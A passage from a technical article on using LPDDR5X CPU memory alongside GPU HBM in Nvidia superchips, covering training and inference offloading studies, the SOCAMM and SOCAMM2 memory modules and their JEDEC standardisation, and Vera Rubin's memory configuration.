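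Most training uses mixed precision. The GPU calculates with 16-bit numbers because they are faster, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't erase small corrections. Together these take 16 bytes per parameter:

| Data | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 |
| Optimizer state: 32-bit weights | 4 |
| Optimizer state: average gradient | 4 |
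| Optimizer state: average squared gradient | 4 |

The GPU uses the weights and gradients throughout the training step but needs the optimizer state, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, only for the update at the end. The optimizer state is therefore the obvious choice to offload to the CPU's memory.

A Grace Hopper with 96 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR5X can hold a model of 6 billion parameters if everything stays in HBM, at 16 bytes per parameter. Moving the optimizer state to LPDDR5X leaves only 4 bytes per parameter in HBM, which raises the maximum to 24 billion parameters. The optimizer state for a model of that size takes 288 GB, leaving 192 GB of the LPDDR5X free. HBM is still the limit, so fitting a larger model would require moving gradients or weights out of it too.

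Real limits are lower because training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the GPU needs again during the backward pass. In *SuperOffload*, Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found that a 96 GB Hopper GPU could train a model with at most 3.5 billion parameters using HBM alone.

### What offloading adds to a training step

The CPU can run the optimizer, so the optimizer's state can stay in LPDDR5X. The GPU sends its gradients over the link, and the CPU updates the weights and sends them back in 16-bit form. For a model with 20 billion parameters, that is 40 GB in each direction. At about 375 GB/s, a typical measured copy speed for a 480 GB superchip, the two transfers take 0.2 seconds. Over a PCIe connection carrying 32 GB/s, they would take 2.5 seconds.

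The update takes much longer than the transfers. For each parameter, the CPU reads 12 bytes of optimizer state and 2 bytes of gradient, then writes 12 bytes of new state and 2 bytes of new weight. The total is 28 bytes per parameter, or 560 GB for the whole model. A Grace CPU with 480 GB of memory can sustain 350 GB/s, so moving this data takes 1.6 seconds. Lian and colleagues measured a similar speed: their version of Adam for Grace updated 8 billion parameters in 0.608 seconds, which scales to 1.5 seconds for 20 billion. At 28 bytes per parameter, their program moved about 368 GB/s, close to the most this memory can deliver. LPDDR5X bandwidth therefore seems to limit the speed more than the link or the CPU's arithmetic does.

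Neither cost depends on the size of the batch, but the GPU's work does. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text about four characters long), according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). If the GPU sustains 500 trillion operations per second, about half its peak, the times for the 20-billion-parameter model are:

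| | Batch of 2,048 tokens | Batch of 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU computation | 0.5 s | 15.7 s |
| Transfers over the link | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Update on the CPU | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Total with no overlap | 2.3 s | 17.5 s |
| Share due to offloading | 79% | 10% |

The GPU would spend most of its time waiting with the small batch, but with the large one, offloading adds little time even if nothing overlaps. Good software can hide part of the remaining 10% by starting the update before the GPU has finished. Computation and offloading take equal time at about 7,600 tokens. This figure doesn't depend on model size, because computation, transfers and updates all grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A large batch doesn't have to fit in memory, because the GPU can process it in small pieces, add up the gradients and update the weights once.

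### SuperOffload: 25 billion parameters on one superchip

Lian and colleagues first ran an existing offloading program, ZeRO-Offload, on a GH200. The GPU was idle for 40 to 50% of each step. ZeRO-Offload dates from the PCIe era, when the main aim was to send as little data as possible between the CPU and GPU. On the GH200, the bigger problem was that each processor had to wait for the other. The GH200's Hopper GPU can do about 330 times as many operations per second as its Grace CPU, compared with about 60 times in the older DGX-2 server, so even a small job left to the CPU can hold up the GPU.

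SuperOffload has four main changes:

1. **A faster optimizer.** The researchers rewrote Adam for Grace's Arm cores. It was about three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version and about 1.3 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload's, which was designed for Intel chips.
2. **Converting numbers on the GPU.** ZeRO-Offload sends 16-bit gradients, which the CPU converts to 32 bits. SuperOffload converts them on the GPU first. This doubles the traffic on the link, but the older method took about twice as long.
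3. **Updating before the checks are finished.** Training software normally waits for all the gradients so that it can check for invalid numbers and scale down any set of gradients that is too large. SuperOffload lets the CPU start updating as gradients arrive and does the checks later. If a check fails, it reverses the update.
4. **Dividing the data differently.** The link can drop to 50 GB/s with small transfers and reaches full speed at about 64 MB, so SuperOffload sends blocks of that size. It also keeps the optimizer state for the last few blocks in HBM. The GPU updates those itself while the CPU finishes the rest.

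The third change could have slowed training if the software had to reverse many updates. In an 80,000-step test with a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 superchips, reversals were frequent in the first 1,000 steps, but only 93 occurred after that. Each reversal took about two seconds.

Lian and colleagues added the changes one at a time while training a 5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Trillion operations per second |
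|---|---|
| Before the changes | 116 |
| With the faster optimizer | 128 |
| With conversion on the GPU | 144 |
| With early updates | 209 |
| With the new division of data | 239 |

Early updates helped most, which fits the finding that waiting was the main problem.

They then compared SuperOffload with four alternatives on one superchip, using a batch size of eight. PyTorch's standard method keeps everything in HBM, while ZeRO-Offload, ZeRO-Infinity and FSDP-Offload all use CPU memory. SuperOffload was on average twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload and trained models of up to 25 billion parameters, compared with 15 billion. ZeRO-Infinity could train models of a similar size to SuperOffload's but was on average 6.7 times slower. SuperOffload's maximum slightly exceeds the 24-billion ceiling calculated above because it can move some of the weights and gradients to LPDDR5X as well.

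SuperOffload was also up to 67% faster than PyTorch using HBM alone, even though it relies on slower memory. Moving the optimizer state to the CPU's memory left the GPU enough room to keep its activations. Without offloading, the GPU had to discard some activations and recompute them, which typically reduces throughput by about a third. The comparison therefore applies when HBM is nearly full, and a GPU with plenty of spare HBM would probably gain much less.

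SuperOffload trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 16 superchips. That is 4.4 times the size of the largest model that Megatron, a system that splits models across GPUs, could train on the same machines with HBM alone. With a method for splitting long texts, SuperOffload also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on million-token sequences using eight superchips.

LPDDR5X lets a GPU train larger models, but it doesn't add computing power. Training a 25-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (20 per parameter) takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. At 239 trillion operations per second, one superchip would need almost ten years. Adapting an existing model of that size with 100 million tokens would take about 17 hours. Lian and colleagues mainly have adapting existing models in mind, for research groups that can't get many GPUs.

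### Keeping the whole model in CPU memory

Two systems from 2026 go further and keep all the weights in CPU memory, sending them to the GPU one layer at a time. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 512,000 tokens with one GH200. While the GPU works on one layer, the software fetches the next and sends the previous layer's gradients back. HBM then mainly holds activations, which take far more space than the model with sequences this long. Lian and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, but 2 TB for activations at a million tokens.

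MegaTrain's largest model, with 120 billion parameters, ran on an H200 GPU rather than a superchip, in a server with 1.5 TB of CPU memory, or 12.5 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, Grace's 480 GB would hold about 38 billion parameters, so CPU memory limits model size with this method.

*Horizon-LM* (2026) uses the same approach, and in its GH200 tests, one GPU had about 500 GB of CPU memory. It sends each layer as one continuous block instead of hundreds of small copies. Like SuperOffload's 64 MB blocks, this is meant to use the link efficiently.

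Streaming weights also needs a reasonably large batch. Lian and colleagues calculated that, with a 450 GB/s link, each load of weights must be used for at least four sequences of 1,024 tokens for computing to take more than 60% of the combined computing and transfer time.

### Offloading on Grace Blackwell

Nvidia's 2026 report describes offloading on a much larger system, with 256 GB200 GPUs training DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 685 billion parameters. The system spreads the optimizer state over all the GPUs, so each holds only about 32 GB, including the 32-bit weights. The software moves this data to LPDDR5X after each update and back to the GPU before the next. The GPU still does the update, which avoids the slow CPU stage in the calculation above.

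Offloading freed 15 to 20 GB of HBM per GPU and added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. Nvidia's tuned configuration used a batch of 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens and processed 4,020 tokens per second per GPU. With a batch this large, each step took about 33 seconds, so offloading accounted for only 0.3 to 0.6% of the step time.

The offloaded state took up at most about 8% of each GPU's 240 GB share of the LPDDR5X. A large cluster already has a lot of HBM, so LPDDR5X is more of a convenience there than a requirement. Freeing HBM still saved computation, because the software had to recalculate the activations of only one type of component on GB200, compared with four on H100 GPUs, which have less HBM and a slower link to the CPU.

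Activations can move to CPU memory too. Without memory-saving measures, DeepSeek-V3 would need 199.5 GB per GPU at 16-bit precision, and activations would take 131 GB of that. Nvidia reports that offloading some activations cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB and lowered throughput by 1.6%. With Qwen3-235B, offloading let the engineers split the work across GPUs more efficiently, and throughput rose by 15%. Nvidia doesn't say which GPU it used for these two tests, but the memory use rules out Hopper, which has at most 144 GB.

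*Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) finds that offloading activations can also save energy. Offloading reduced the energy per training step for every model size tested, and saved the most when transfers ran while the GPU was computing. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GPU power fell from 469 to 459 watts and throughput stayed about the same. The CPU and its memory did a little more work, but the whole superchip's power changed by only about 1%.

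### Generating text with the weights in LPDDR5X

If a language model has 400 GB of weights in LPDDR5X, the GPU has to read all of them over the link for each token, which takes about 0.9 seconds at 450 GB/s. The 480 GB version of Grace would need more than a second because its memory supplies at most 384 GB/s. A single user would get about one token per second. HBM at 4 TB/s could deliver the same data in a tenth of a second.

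Serving many users together helps, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. But a Hopper GPU can do 990 trillion operations per second, and with 16-bit weights it does one operation per byte of weights for each token. To keep the GPU busy over a 450 GB/s link, each pass would have to process about 2,200 tokens. Two or three long documents provide that many in training, but text generation requires about 2,200 simultaneous conversations, each with its own KV cache.

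Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a GH200 with model weights in the Grace CPU's LPDDR5X, using software that serves many requests at once. Throughput was only 4 to 22% of what it was with the weights in HBM, and each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy. The throughput range is consistent with the Hopper GPU reading LPDDR5X at roughly a tenth of the speed of HBM. Their main energy figures for the GH200 cover the GPU and HBM but not the CPU and its memory, so total energy use may be higher.

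LPDDR5X can let a superchip run a model too large for its HBM, but slowly. That may be acceptable for a researcher who wants to try out a large model or process documents overnight. For a company with many customers, spreading the weights over the HBM of several GPUs makes more sense.

### Idle experts

Mixture-of-experts models need only part of their weights for each token. They contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them at each layer. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token.

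DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 343 GB with its weights compressed to four bits, so it would fit in Grace's LPDDR5X. The parameters used for each token take up only 18.5 GB, which the GPU could read in about 48 milliseconds at 384 GB/s. That would give a single user about 20 tokens per second, compared with about one if the GPU had to read all the parameters for each token. Real software would be somewhat slower, because the router chooses a layer's experts only when processing reaches that layer, which leaves little time to fetch them in advance. But keeping the most frequently used experts in HBM would avoid many of the transfers.

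This advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once, because different tokens use different experts. With one or a few users, most experts are idle on each pass. If the router picked all experts equally often, 32 simultaneous tokens would use about 64% of the experts in each layer, and 100 tokens would use about 96%. A busy commercial server would therefore use nearly all of them on every pass.

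### Moving the KV cache

The KV cache grows with each conversation, and when HBM is full, new requests have to wait. *Pie* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) moves part of the cache to LPDDR5X on a GH200. A model always works through its layers in the same order, so the order in which the GPU will need each part of the cache is known in advance. When a layer finishes, Pie moves out its part of the cache, because the GPU won't need it again until the next token, and brings back the parts for upcoming layers.

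The GPU doesn't have to wait as long as the transfers finish within the time it takes to compute a token:

number of layers moved × time to move one ≤ total number of layers × time to compute one

Pie starts with the whole cache in HBM and gradually moves parts of it to the CPU's memory. It stops when the link is full, when the GPU starts waiting or when throughput no longer improves. Xu and colleagues also tried every setting, and this automatic method came within 2% of the best one.

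In tests with three models of 13 or 30 billion parameters, Pie had up to 1.9 times the throughput and half the delay of vLLM, the widely used program on which it is built. However, the tests limited the cache in HBM to between 3 and 12 GB. A single 2,048-token request to OPT-13B, one of the smaller models, takes up 1.6 GB, so 3 GB holds only one. At 12 GB, the two programs performed about the same. OPT-13B's weights take up only about 26 GB of the GPU's 96 GB, so a normal server would have far more than 12 GB available for the cache. Pie also made little difference when there were few requests. The results show that LPDDR5X can relieve a shortage of HBM, but a GH200 with most of its HBM free would gain less.

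The time limit also means that a GPU can use only a small part of the LPDDR5X in this way. Xu and colleagues measured 419 GB/s from CPU to GPU and 371 GB/s in the other direction. If a token takes 40 milliseconds to compute, the slower direction can carry about 15 GB in that time. The remaining LPDDR5X can't hold cache that the GPU needs for every token, however large it is. (The 419 GB/s exceeds Nvidia's rating for the 480 GB version, as did the 2024 result of Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, so some of these superchips may have faster memory than the datasheet suggests.)

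The rest of the LPDDR5X can hold caches for paused conversations. When a user returns, the server can either reload the cache or recalculate it from the earlier text. With OPT-13B, each token has 800 KB of cache, which takes about 2 microseconds to reload at 375 GB/s. Recalculating it at 500 trillion operations per second takes about 52 microseconds, or about 25 times as long. The server reloads the cache once for each reply instead of once for each token.

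Reloading the cache can still take up most of the time when a user asks a short question about a long document. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates the effect for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. In document questions, the typical request has about 5,000 cached tokens for each new one, so the GPU has very little to compute while it waits for the cache. In one test over PCIe, with 65,000 cached tokens and 64 new ones, transfers took up 99% of the time. The paper also calculates that transfers would remain the bottleneck on GB200. That calculation assumes a one-way link speed of 900 GB/s, twice the real figure, so the actual bottleneck would be worse. Even a slow reload, though, can be much quicker than processing the whole document again.

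### Partitioned GPUs

Some programs need only a fraction of a GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into as many as seven slices, each with its own processors and HBM. On a 96 GB Hopper, the smallest slice has about 12 GB of HBM that a program can use, and the next size up has about 25 GB. A program that needs 16 GB must use the larger slice, which leaves about 9 GB unused. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose running such a program on the smaller slice and putting the overflow in the CPU's LPDDR5X.

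Their measurements on a GH200 show why this might work. The smallest slice of the GPU gets only about an eighth of the HBM bandwidth, or 436 GB/s, but it can still use much of the link to the CPU's memory. It read LPDDR5X at 222 GB/s, about half the speed of its HBM, whereas for a whole GPU, LPDDR5X is about nine times slower than HBM. The program has to read the CPU's memory directly to reach this speed. A slice got only 47 GB/s with the GPU's copy engines, which handle transfers in the background.

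The slices share one link, which limits how many can use it at once. Llama 3 8B, a language model used as one of the test programs, has about 16 GB of weights at 16 bits. Based on the bandwidth figures, the smallest slice, with roughly 4 GB of the weights in LPDDR5X, would take about 46 milliseconds to read them all. The next size up would take 18 milliseconds. If seven of the smallest slices did this at once, the link would slow each to more than 100 milliseconds, and four of the larger slices would produce about three times as many tokens in total as those seven.

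The method looks better for programs that run out of HBM only briefly. Schieffer and colleagues included one such program, a database search with the FAISS library, which exceeds the small slice's memory for a very short part of its run. The slow reads delay such a program only a little, and the operator can leave the rest of the GPU to other users.

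## 2025 to 2026: From Nvidia's SOCAMM to the SOCAMM2 standard

The superchips in these experiments all have LPDDR5X soldered to the board. When Nvidia designed them, no standard LPDDR5X module could hold as much memory as the GB200 required, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron and SK hynix unveil new LPDDR5X SOCAMM memory up to 128GB*. JEDEC had a standard for flat, removable modules, called CAMM2, but computer makers use those mainly in laptops. Nvidia set out with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix to develop a smaller, denser version for servers, which became known as SOCAMM (small outline compression attached memory module).

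### From prototype to postponement

The plan dates back to at least October 2024, when the market research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia to replace soldered memory with modules from GB300 onwards, as the title of its *SO-CAMM Incorporated Since GB300 to Replace Initial On-Board Method* (2024) indicates. In February 2025, Korean media reported that Nvidia and the memory makers were exchanging prototypes and that mass production might start by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Next-Gen HBM?* (2025). Nvidia was working outside JEDEC at this stage. In *NVIDIA Preparing "SOCAMM" Memory Standard for AI PCs Similar to Project DIGITS* (2025), TechPowerUp expected the module to appear in small desktop AI computers.

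On March 18, Micron (2025) announced a 128 GB module for GB300 and said volume production had begun. The module has 64 dies of 16 Gb each, in four packages of sixteen. Four modules provide 512 data pins and 512 GB, the same as the memory of one Grace CPU, so Nvidia could in principle switch from soldered memory to modules without changing the CPU.

SOCAMM needed a new circuit board. TrendForce's *SOCAMM Ignites a New Memory War After HBM* (2025) cites a ZDNet report that Nvidia first designed GB300 around a board called Cordelia, which combined SOCAMM memory with two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs. Cordelia reportedly had reliability problems, including data loss, and the SOCAMM modules had problems with heat and stability. ZDNet reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had postponed SOCAMM to its next generation, Rubin, due in 2026.

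The Financial Times gave a different reason for the change of board. According to Tom's Hardware's summary in *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, two suppliers had reported installation difficulties, so Nvidia went back to Bianca, the board it already used for GB200. As a result, operators would not be able to replace individual GPUs. Both newspapers blame the new board at least in part, so the delay is weak evidence against the module itself.

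Nvidia still seemed to have large plans for SOCAMM. In a July 2025 article on the "memory war", TrendForce reported that the company aimed to buy up to 800,000 modules that year. That would have been enough for 200,000 Grace CPUs at four modules each, with a total capacity of about 100,000 TB at 128 GB per module. TrendForce put SOCAMM's price at 25 to 33% of HBM's, close to the cost ratio per gigabyte that Nvidia had given in 2022.

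In September 2025, the Korean newspaper etnews reported that Nvidia had dropped the first version, now called SOCAMM1, and had begun testing SOCAMM2 with all three memory makers. Technical problems had halted the SOCAMM1 project twice and blocked large orders, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rumored to Ditch SOCAMM1 for Next-Gen SOCAMM2* (2025). Micron may well have been producing modules in volume in March, since a supplier can start before its main customer buys in bulk, but it then lost much of its lead. Samsung was already developing SOCAMM2.

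Etnews expected mass production of SOCAMM2 in early 2026. Its report was only a rumour at the time, but later events fit it. Micron (2026) said on March 16 that its 192 GB SOCAMM2 was in high-volume production for Vera Rubin, the successor to Grace Blackwell.

### The JEDEC standard

SOCAMM1 belonged to Nvidia and worked only with Nvidia's hardware, as Tom's Hardware notes. Nvidia's partners took SOCAMM2 to JEDEC so that other companies could build servers for it and buyers could choose among suppliers. In October 2025, JEDEC announced that it was "nearing completion" of JESD328, the *LPDDR5/5X Small Outline Compression Attached Memory Module (SOCAMM2) Common Standard*. JEDEC gave no publication date and warned that its board could still reject the standard.

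It is unclear whether or when JEDEC published JESD328. In early March 2026, Micron still described itself as helping to define the specification. In April, JEDEC (2026) referred to "today's LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 modules" and to work on a successor. Rambus, which designs support chips for memory modules, calls SOCAMM2 a "JEDEC-standard" module. This wording suggests that the technical content was settled by April, but none of the three gives a date or version number for the final text.

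According to the October notice, JEDEC planned to include the full LPDDR5X data rate, a low-profile outline for crowded server boards, a chip that identifies the module, and tests strict enough for data centers. Manufacturers went ahead before a formal announcement. The dimensions and contact counts below come from them and from press reports, so the published standard could differ in some details.

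### How the module works

A SOCAMM2 module measures 14 by 90 millimetres, about the size of a stick of chewing gum, and lies flat on the board close to the CPU. Its contacts are on the underside, rather than along one edge as on a DDR5 server module. The mounting presses them against matching contacts in a flat socket, which is why the name includes "compression". SOCAMM2 has 694 contacts, compared with 644 on LPCAMM, the laptop version of CAMM for low-power memory.

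LPDDR5X modules need to lie flat and close to the processor because their signals are fast and weak. At 9.6 Gb/s, each bit lasts about 104 picoseconds, and a signal on a circuit board travels about 15 millimetres in that time, so a long wire carries several bits at once. Part of the signal can reflect off a connector and interfere with the bits behind it, and neighbouring wires add noise. According to Rambus, ordinary slotted modules would put LPDDR5X too far from the processor for its signals to stay readable. A flat module shortens the path, and the contacts on its underside avoid the longer route through an edge connector.

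The short, flat shape also helps with cooling. Many AI servers use liquid-cooled metal plates that lie on top of the chips, and a plate can cover a flat module more easily than a row of upright ones.

#### Voltage regulators

LPDDR5X chips run on less than 1 volt, so a small voltage drop on the way to the chip can cause errors. SOCAMM2 deals with this by lowering the voltage on the module itself. Rambus' *SOCAMM2 Server Chipset* describes two types of regulator, rated at 12 and 3 amps, which take a higher voltage from the board and lower it for the memory and the other chips.

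A higher voltage can deliver the same power with less current, and the power lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. For example, a module that uses 10 watts would draw 10 amps at 1 volt but only 2 amps at 5 volts, so the same wire would waste one twenty-fifth as much power. Only the last few millimetres, from the regulator to the memory chips, have to carry the larger current.

#### The SPD chip

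Each module also has a small serial presence detect (SPD) chip that stores its identity and settings. When a server starts, its firmware reads the chip to find the module's capacity and the speed and timings to use. Memory makers usually also record their name, the part number and a serial number on the chip, and this information could interest arms-control inspectors.

Rambus' version combines the SPD memory with a temperature sensor and sends its data over I3C, a two-wire connection. The company lists the same chip for SOCAMM2 and DDR5 server modules, so operators may not have to change their memory-monitoring software much. A separate JEDEC document, JESD406-5, defines the SPD contents for all standard LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X modules.

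### How SOCAMM2 compares

The DDR5 column in this table combines the best figures from several recent modules, and there may be no single product that offers all of them. The widths exclude the extra DDR5 pins for check bits, and the bandwidth for Grace is before error correction.

| | SOCAMM1 | SOCAMM2 | Soldered LPDDR5X (Grace) | DDR5 server module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Flat contacts under pressure | Flat contacts under pressure | Solder | Edge connector in an upright slot |
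| Size | 14 × 90 mm | 14 × 90 mm | Separate packages beside the CPU | 133 mm long |
| Contacts | 694 | 694 | No connector | 288 |
| Data width | 128 bits | 128 bits | 512 bits per CPU | 64 bits |
| Highest rate per pin | 8.53 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | 8.53 Gb/s | 9.2 Gb/s |
| Peak bandwidth | 136.5 GB/s | 153.6 GB/s | 546 GB/s per CPU | 73.6 GB/s |
| Largest capacity | 128 GB | 256 GB | 480 GB usable per CPU | 512 GB |
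| Replaceable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Design controlled by | Nvidia | JEDEC | Nvidia | JEDEC |

*DDR6 RAM shrinks by 44% while delivering 4X DDR5's baseline bandwidth* (Liu, 2026) gives the length of the DDR5 module. The rate is that of a 256 GB module that Micron (2026) began sampling in May, and the capacity is that of the Micron module described in Evertiq's *Micron advances memory innovation with ultra-dense module for servers* (2026). Both Micron modules connect their stacked dies with through-silicon vias, so vertical connections alone don't distinguish HBM from ordinary server memory.

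SOCAMM2 is 12.5% faster than SOCAMM1 and has the same outline and number of contacts. For most buyers, the more important difference is probably that several companies can make and use SOCAMM2.

Much of SOCAMM's bandwidth advantage over a DDR5 module comes from having twice as many data pins. Micron advertised the first SOCAMM as having "over 2.5 times" the bandwidth of a DDR5 module with the same capacity, comparing 136.5 GB/s with 51.2 GB/s for DDR5 at 6,400 MT/s. Per pin, the SOCAMM was only a third faster. SOCAMM2's lead per pin falls to about 4% against the newest DDR5, which runs at 9,200 MT/s. A designer with room for two such DDR5 modules in place of each SOCAMM2 can get nearly the same bandwidth.

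SOCAMM's clearest space saving is in height, which matters in the thin, liquid-cooled trays of an AI rack. The saving in board area is harder to judge. Micron says its module has a third of the footprint of a DDR5 module, but that figure compares the areas of the two modules' faces. A DDR5 module stands on its edge, so it covers much less of the board than its face area suggests.

Micron also says that SOCAMM uses a third of the power of DDR5 modules. In March 2025 it compared one 128 GB SOCAMM with two 128 GB DDR5 modules, which together had twice the capacity. Micron (2026) made a fairer comparison between one 128 GB SOCAMM2 and two 64 GB DDR5 modules, which matched it in total capacity and width, and again reported a third. Samsung, which sells both types of memory, claims a smaller saving of about 50% for LPDDR5X. The reduction seems likely to be between half and two-thirds, depending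 on the modules and on how busy the memory is.

### Capacities from 48 to 256 GB

The largest module doubled in capacity within a year. Micron's first SOCAMM held 128 GB. In October 2025, Micron began sending customers samples of a 192 GB SOCAMM2 (Micron, 2025), and by March 2026 that module was in high-volume production. Samples of a 256 GB version followed on March 3, 2026.

The increase comes from denser dies, which add capacity without putting more dies on the same wires. The 256 GB module still has 64 dies, but each holds 32 Gb, twice as much as a die in the first SOCAMM. If the 192 GB version also has 64 dies, each must hold 24 Gb.

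Micron's full range in March 2026 ran from 48 to 256 GB. It may include a 96 GB module, but Micron's announcements don't name one. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided in June 2026 to halve the SOCAMM capacity of its Vera Rubin superchips because of a shortage. A 96 GB module would make sense after that decision, since it has half the capacity of a 192 GB module.

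Micron has published two test results to show how larger modules affect a language model's time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer starts to appear. For the 192 GB module, it claimed a reduction of more than 80%. However, Micron ran that test on a GH200 NVL2, whose LPDDR5X is soldered. The result supports the idea that LPDDR5X is useful for storing KV caches, but it doesn't measure SOCAMM2's performance.

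In the second test, Micron considered 16 users of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, with each user having a context of 500,000 tokens. It projected a wait of 0.28 seconds with 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X per CPU and 0.12 seconds with 2 TB, so a third more memory would make the response 2.3 times as fast.

The size of the KV cache helps to explain such a large effect. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each stores a key and a value for eight attention heads, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes:

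2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

For 500,000 tokens, that is about 164 GB per user, or 2.6 TB for all 16 users. The cache exceeds the smaller memory by about 1.1 TB and the larger one by 0.6 TB. The server has to put the excess in HBM, fetch it from slower storage or calculate it again. A server with few enough users or short enough documents to fit everything into 1.5 TB would gain little from the extra capacity.

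### What replaceable memory changes for operators

Repairs become much cheaper. When memory fails, a technician can shut down the server and swap the module instead of the whole board.

Being able to replace individual modules matters more as the number of dies grows. An NVL72 rack has 36 CPUs. With eight modules per CPU and 64 dies per module, it has 18,432 LPDDR5X dies. Memory makers don't publish failure rates for these modules. But if one die in 10,000 failed beyond repair each year, an operator would replace about two modules per rack annually. With soldered memory, the same failures would mean replacing about two superchips, each with a CPU and two expensive GPUs.

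Operators can also change the memory capacity after they buy the server, which isn't possible with GH200. They have less freedom than with DDR5, though, because an eight-channel CPU takes one module per channel. Leaving half the sockets empty would halve the bandwidth, and once the sockets are full, the operator can add capacity only by replacing the modules with larger ones. The old modules could then go into another server.

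Modules make it easier for Nvidia to respond to shortages. Nvidia can use the same board with different memory capacities or suppliers, and can add the memory late in assembly.

LPDDR5X on a module still lacks DDR5's protection against the failure of a whole chip. The module makes repairs faster but does little to prevent a chip failure from crashing the server. It also adds 694 pressure contacts, any of which could be dirty or poorly aligned. The reported installation and data-loss problems with Cordelia suggest that this risk deserves attention, although it isn't known whether the contacts caused them.

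### Adoption beyond Nvidia

By late 2026, other companies were investing in the format. Rambus offers a full set of support chips for LPDDR5X modules and presents them as a way to replace soldered memory with parts that operators can detach and upgrade. The electronics distributor DigiKey lists a 694-position socket from the connector maker Amphenol for sale (*CMM5S1001001A*). A server manufacturer can therefore buy the main parts without going through Nvidia.

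SOCAMM2 modules also need a CPU that can use them. In October 2026, AMD showed EPYC Verano, an LPDDR5X processor it plans to release in 2027. This is a significant step for a major maker of server CPUs, but AMD's doubts about the modules' reliability suggest that LPDDR5X will be used alongside DDR5 in the server market rather than generally replace it.

SK hynix was increasing its production of SOCAMM2 in late 2026. It had already been promoting the format beyond Nvidia and its partners, and had shown its modules at an Intel event in Seoul in July 2025. Competition among the three memory makers should help buyers, but all three also make HBM and DDR5, so having a second or third supplier doesn't guarantee enough LPDDR5X.

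DDR6, the next generation of DDR, will have modules 74 millimetres long, shorter than a SOCAMM2. Speeds will start at 12,800 MT/s, and capacities will reach up to 1 TB (JEDEC's preview, described in Liu's article on DDR6). When DDR6 modules arrive, SOCAMM2 may lose some of its advantages in size and speed, and would then have to compete mainly on power consumption.

### LPDDR6 modules

JEDEC is working on a SOCAMM2 standard for LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory. It published the basic LPDDR6 standard in July 2025, and in April 2026 it previewed changes for data centers.

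The first change would allow more dies per channel. An LPDDR5X die usually has 16 data pins. LPDDR6 raises this to 24, but JEDEC plans to let a die use only 12 or 6 of them. Four dies using six pins each could then fill the same 24-bit width as one die using all 24, with four times the capacity. Each data wire would still connect to only one die, which avoids the slowdown of the largest Grace memories.

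LPDDR6 would also let customers choose how much capacity to reserve for error-correction check bits, whereas Grace reserves a fixed sixteenth. JEDEC intends this to have little effect on peak speed. JEDEC also mentions a future density of 512 GB. If that is the capacity of a module, it would be twice that of today's largest SOCAMM2.

On October 14, 2026, Rambus said that a power-management chip for LPDDR6 SOCAMM2 modules was "currently sampling to lead customers", according to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Advances Power-Efficient AI Infrastructure with Industry-Leading PMIC Designed for LPDDR6 SOCAMM2*. The chip converts the voltage, switches on the power supplies in the right order and protects the module against electrical faults. The modules were still in development.

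Operators probably won't be able to put LPDDR6 into the servers they already own, even though JEDEC promises a "clear upgrade path" from LPDDR5X modules. The CPU's memory controller has to support the new signals, and the 128 data pins of today's module don't divide evenly into the groups of 24 that LPDDR6 uses. The upgrade path is more likely to help server designers, who could keep a similar module shape and cooling system when they move to a new CPU.

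## 2026: Vera Rubin, the memory shortage and the share of memory outside HBM

Vera, the successor to Grace, is Nvidia's first CPU to use SOCAMM2 modules. It has 88 cores and eight module sockets. Eight 192 GB modules give it 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, about three times as much as Grace has. Each module delivers up to 153.6 GB/s, so all eight provide up to 1,229 GB/s (Nvidia advertises 1.2 TB/s), more than twice Grace's bandwidth.

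Customers can also buy Vera with less memory. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 256 GB to 1.5 TB per CPU and reports Nvidia's claim that a full set of modules draws 30 to 40 watts. At full speed, 40 watts would be about 4 picojoules per bit, less than half of what Micron's test of Grace Hopper implies, so Nvidia's figure is probably for a lighter load.

A Vera Rubin superchip joins one Vera CPU to two Rubin GPUs. The link between them carries 1.8 TB/s, or 900 GB/s each way if Nvidia counts both directions, as it did for Grace. At that rate, the link is slower than Vera's memory, unlike in the 480 GB version of Grace, so two GPUs reading from that memory at once can get at most 450 GB/s each. Each GPU's HBM4 delivers 19.2 TB/s, about 43 times as much.

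### The NVL72 rack and the CPU rack

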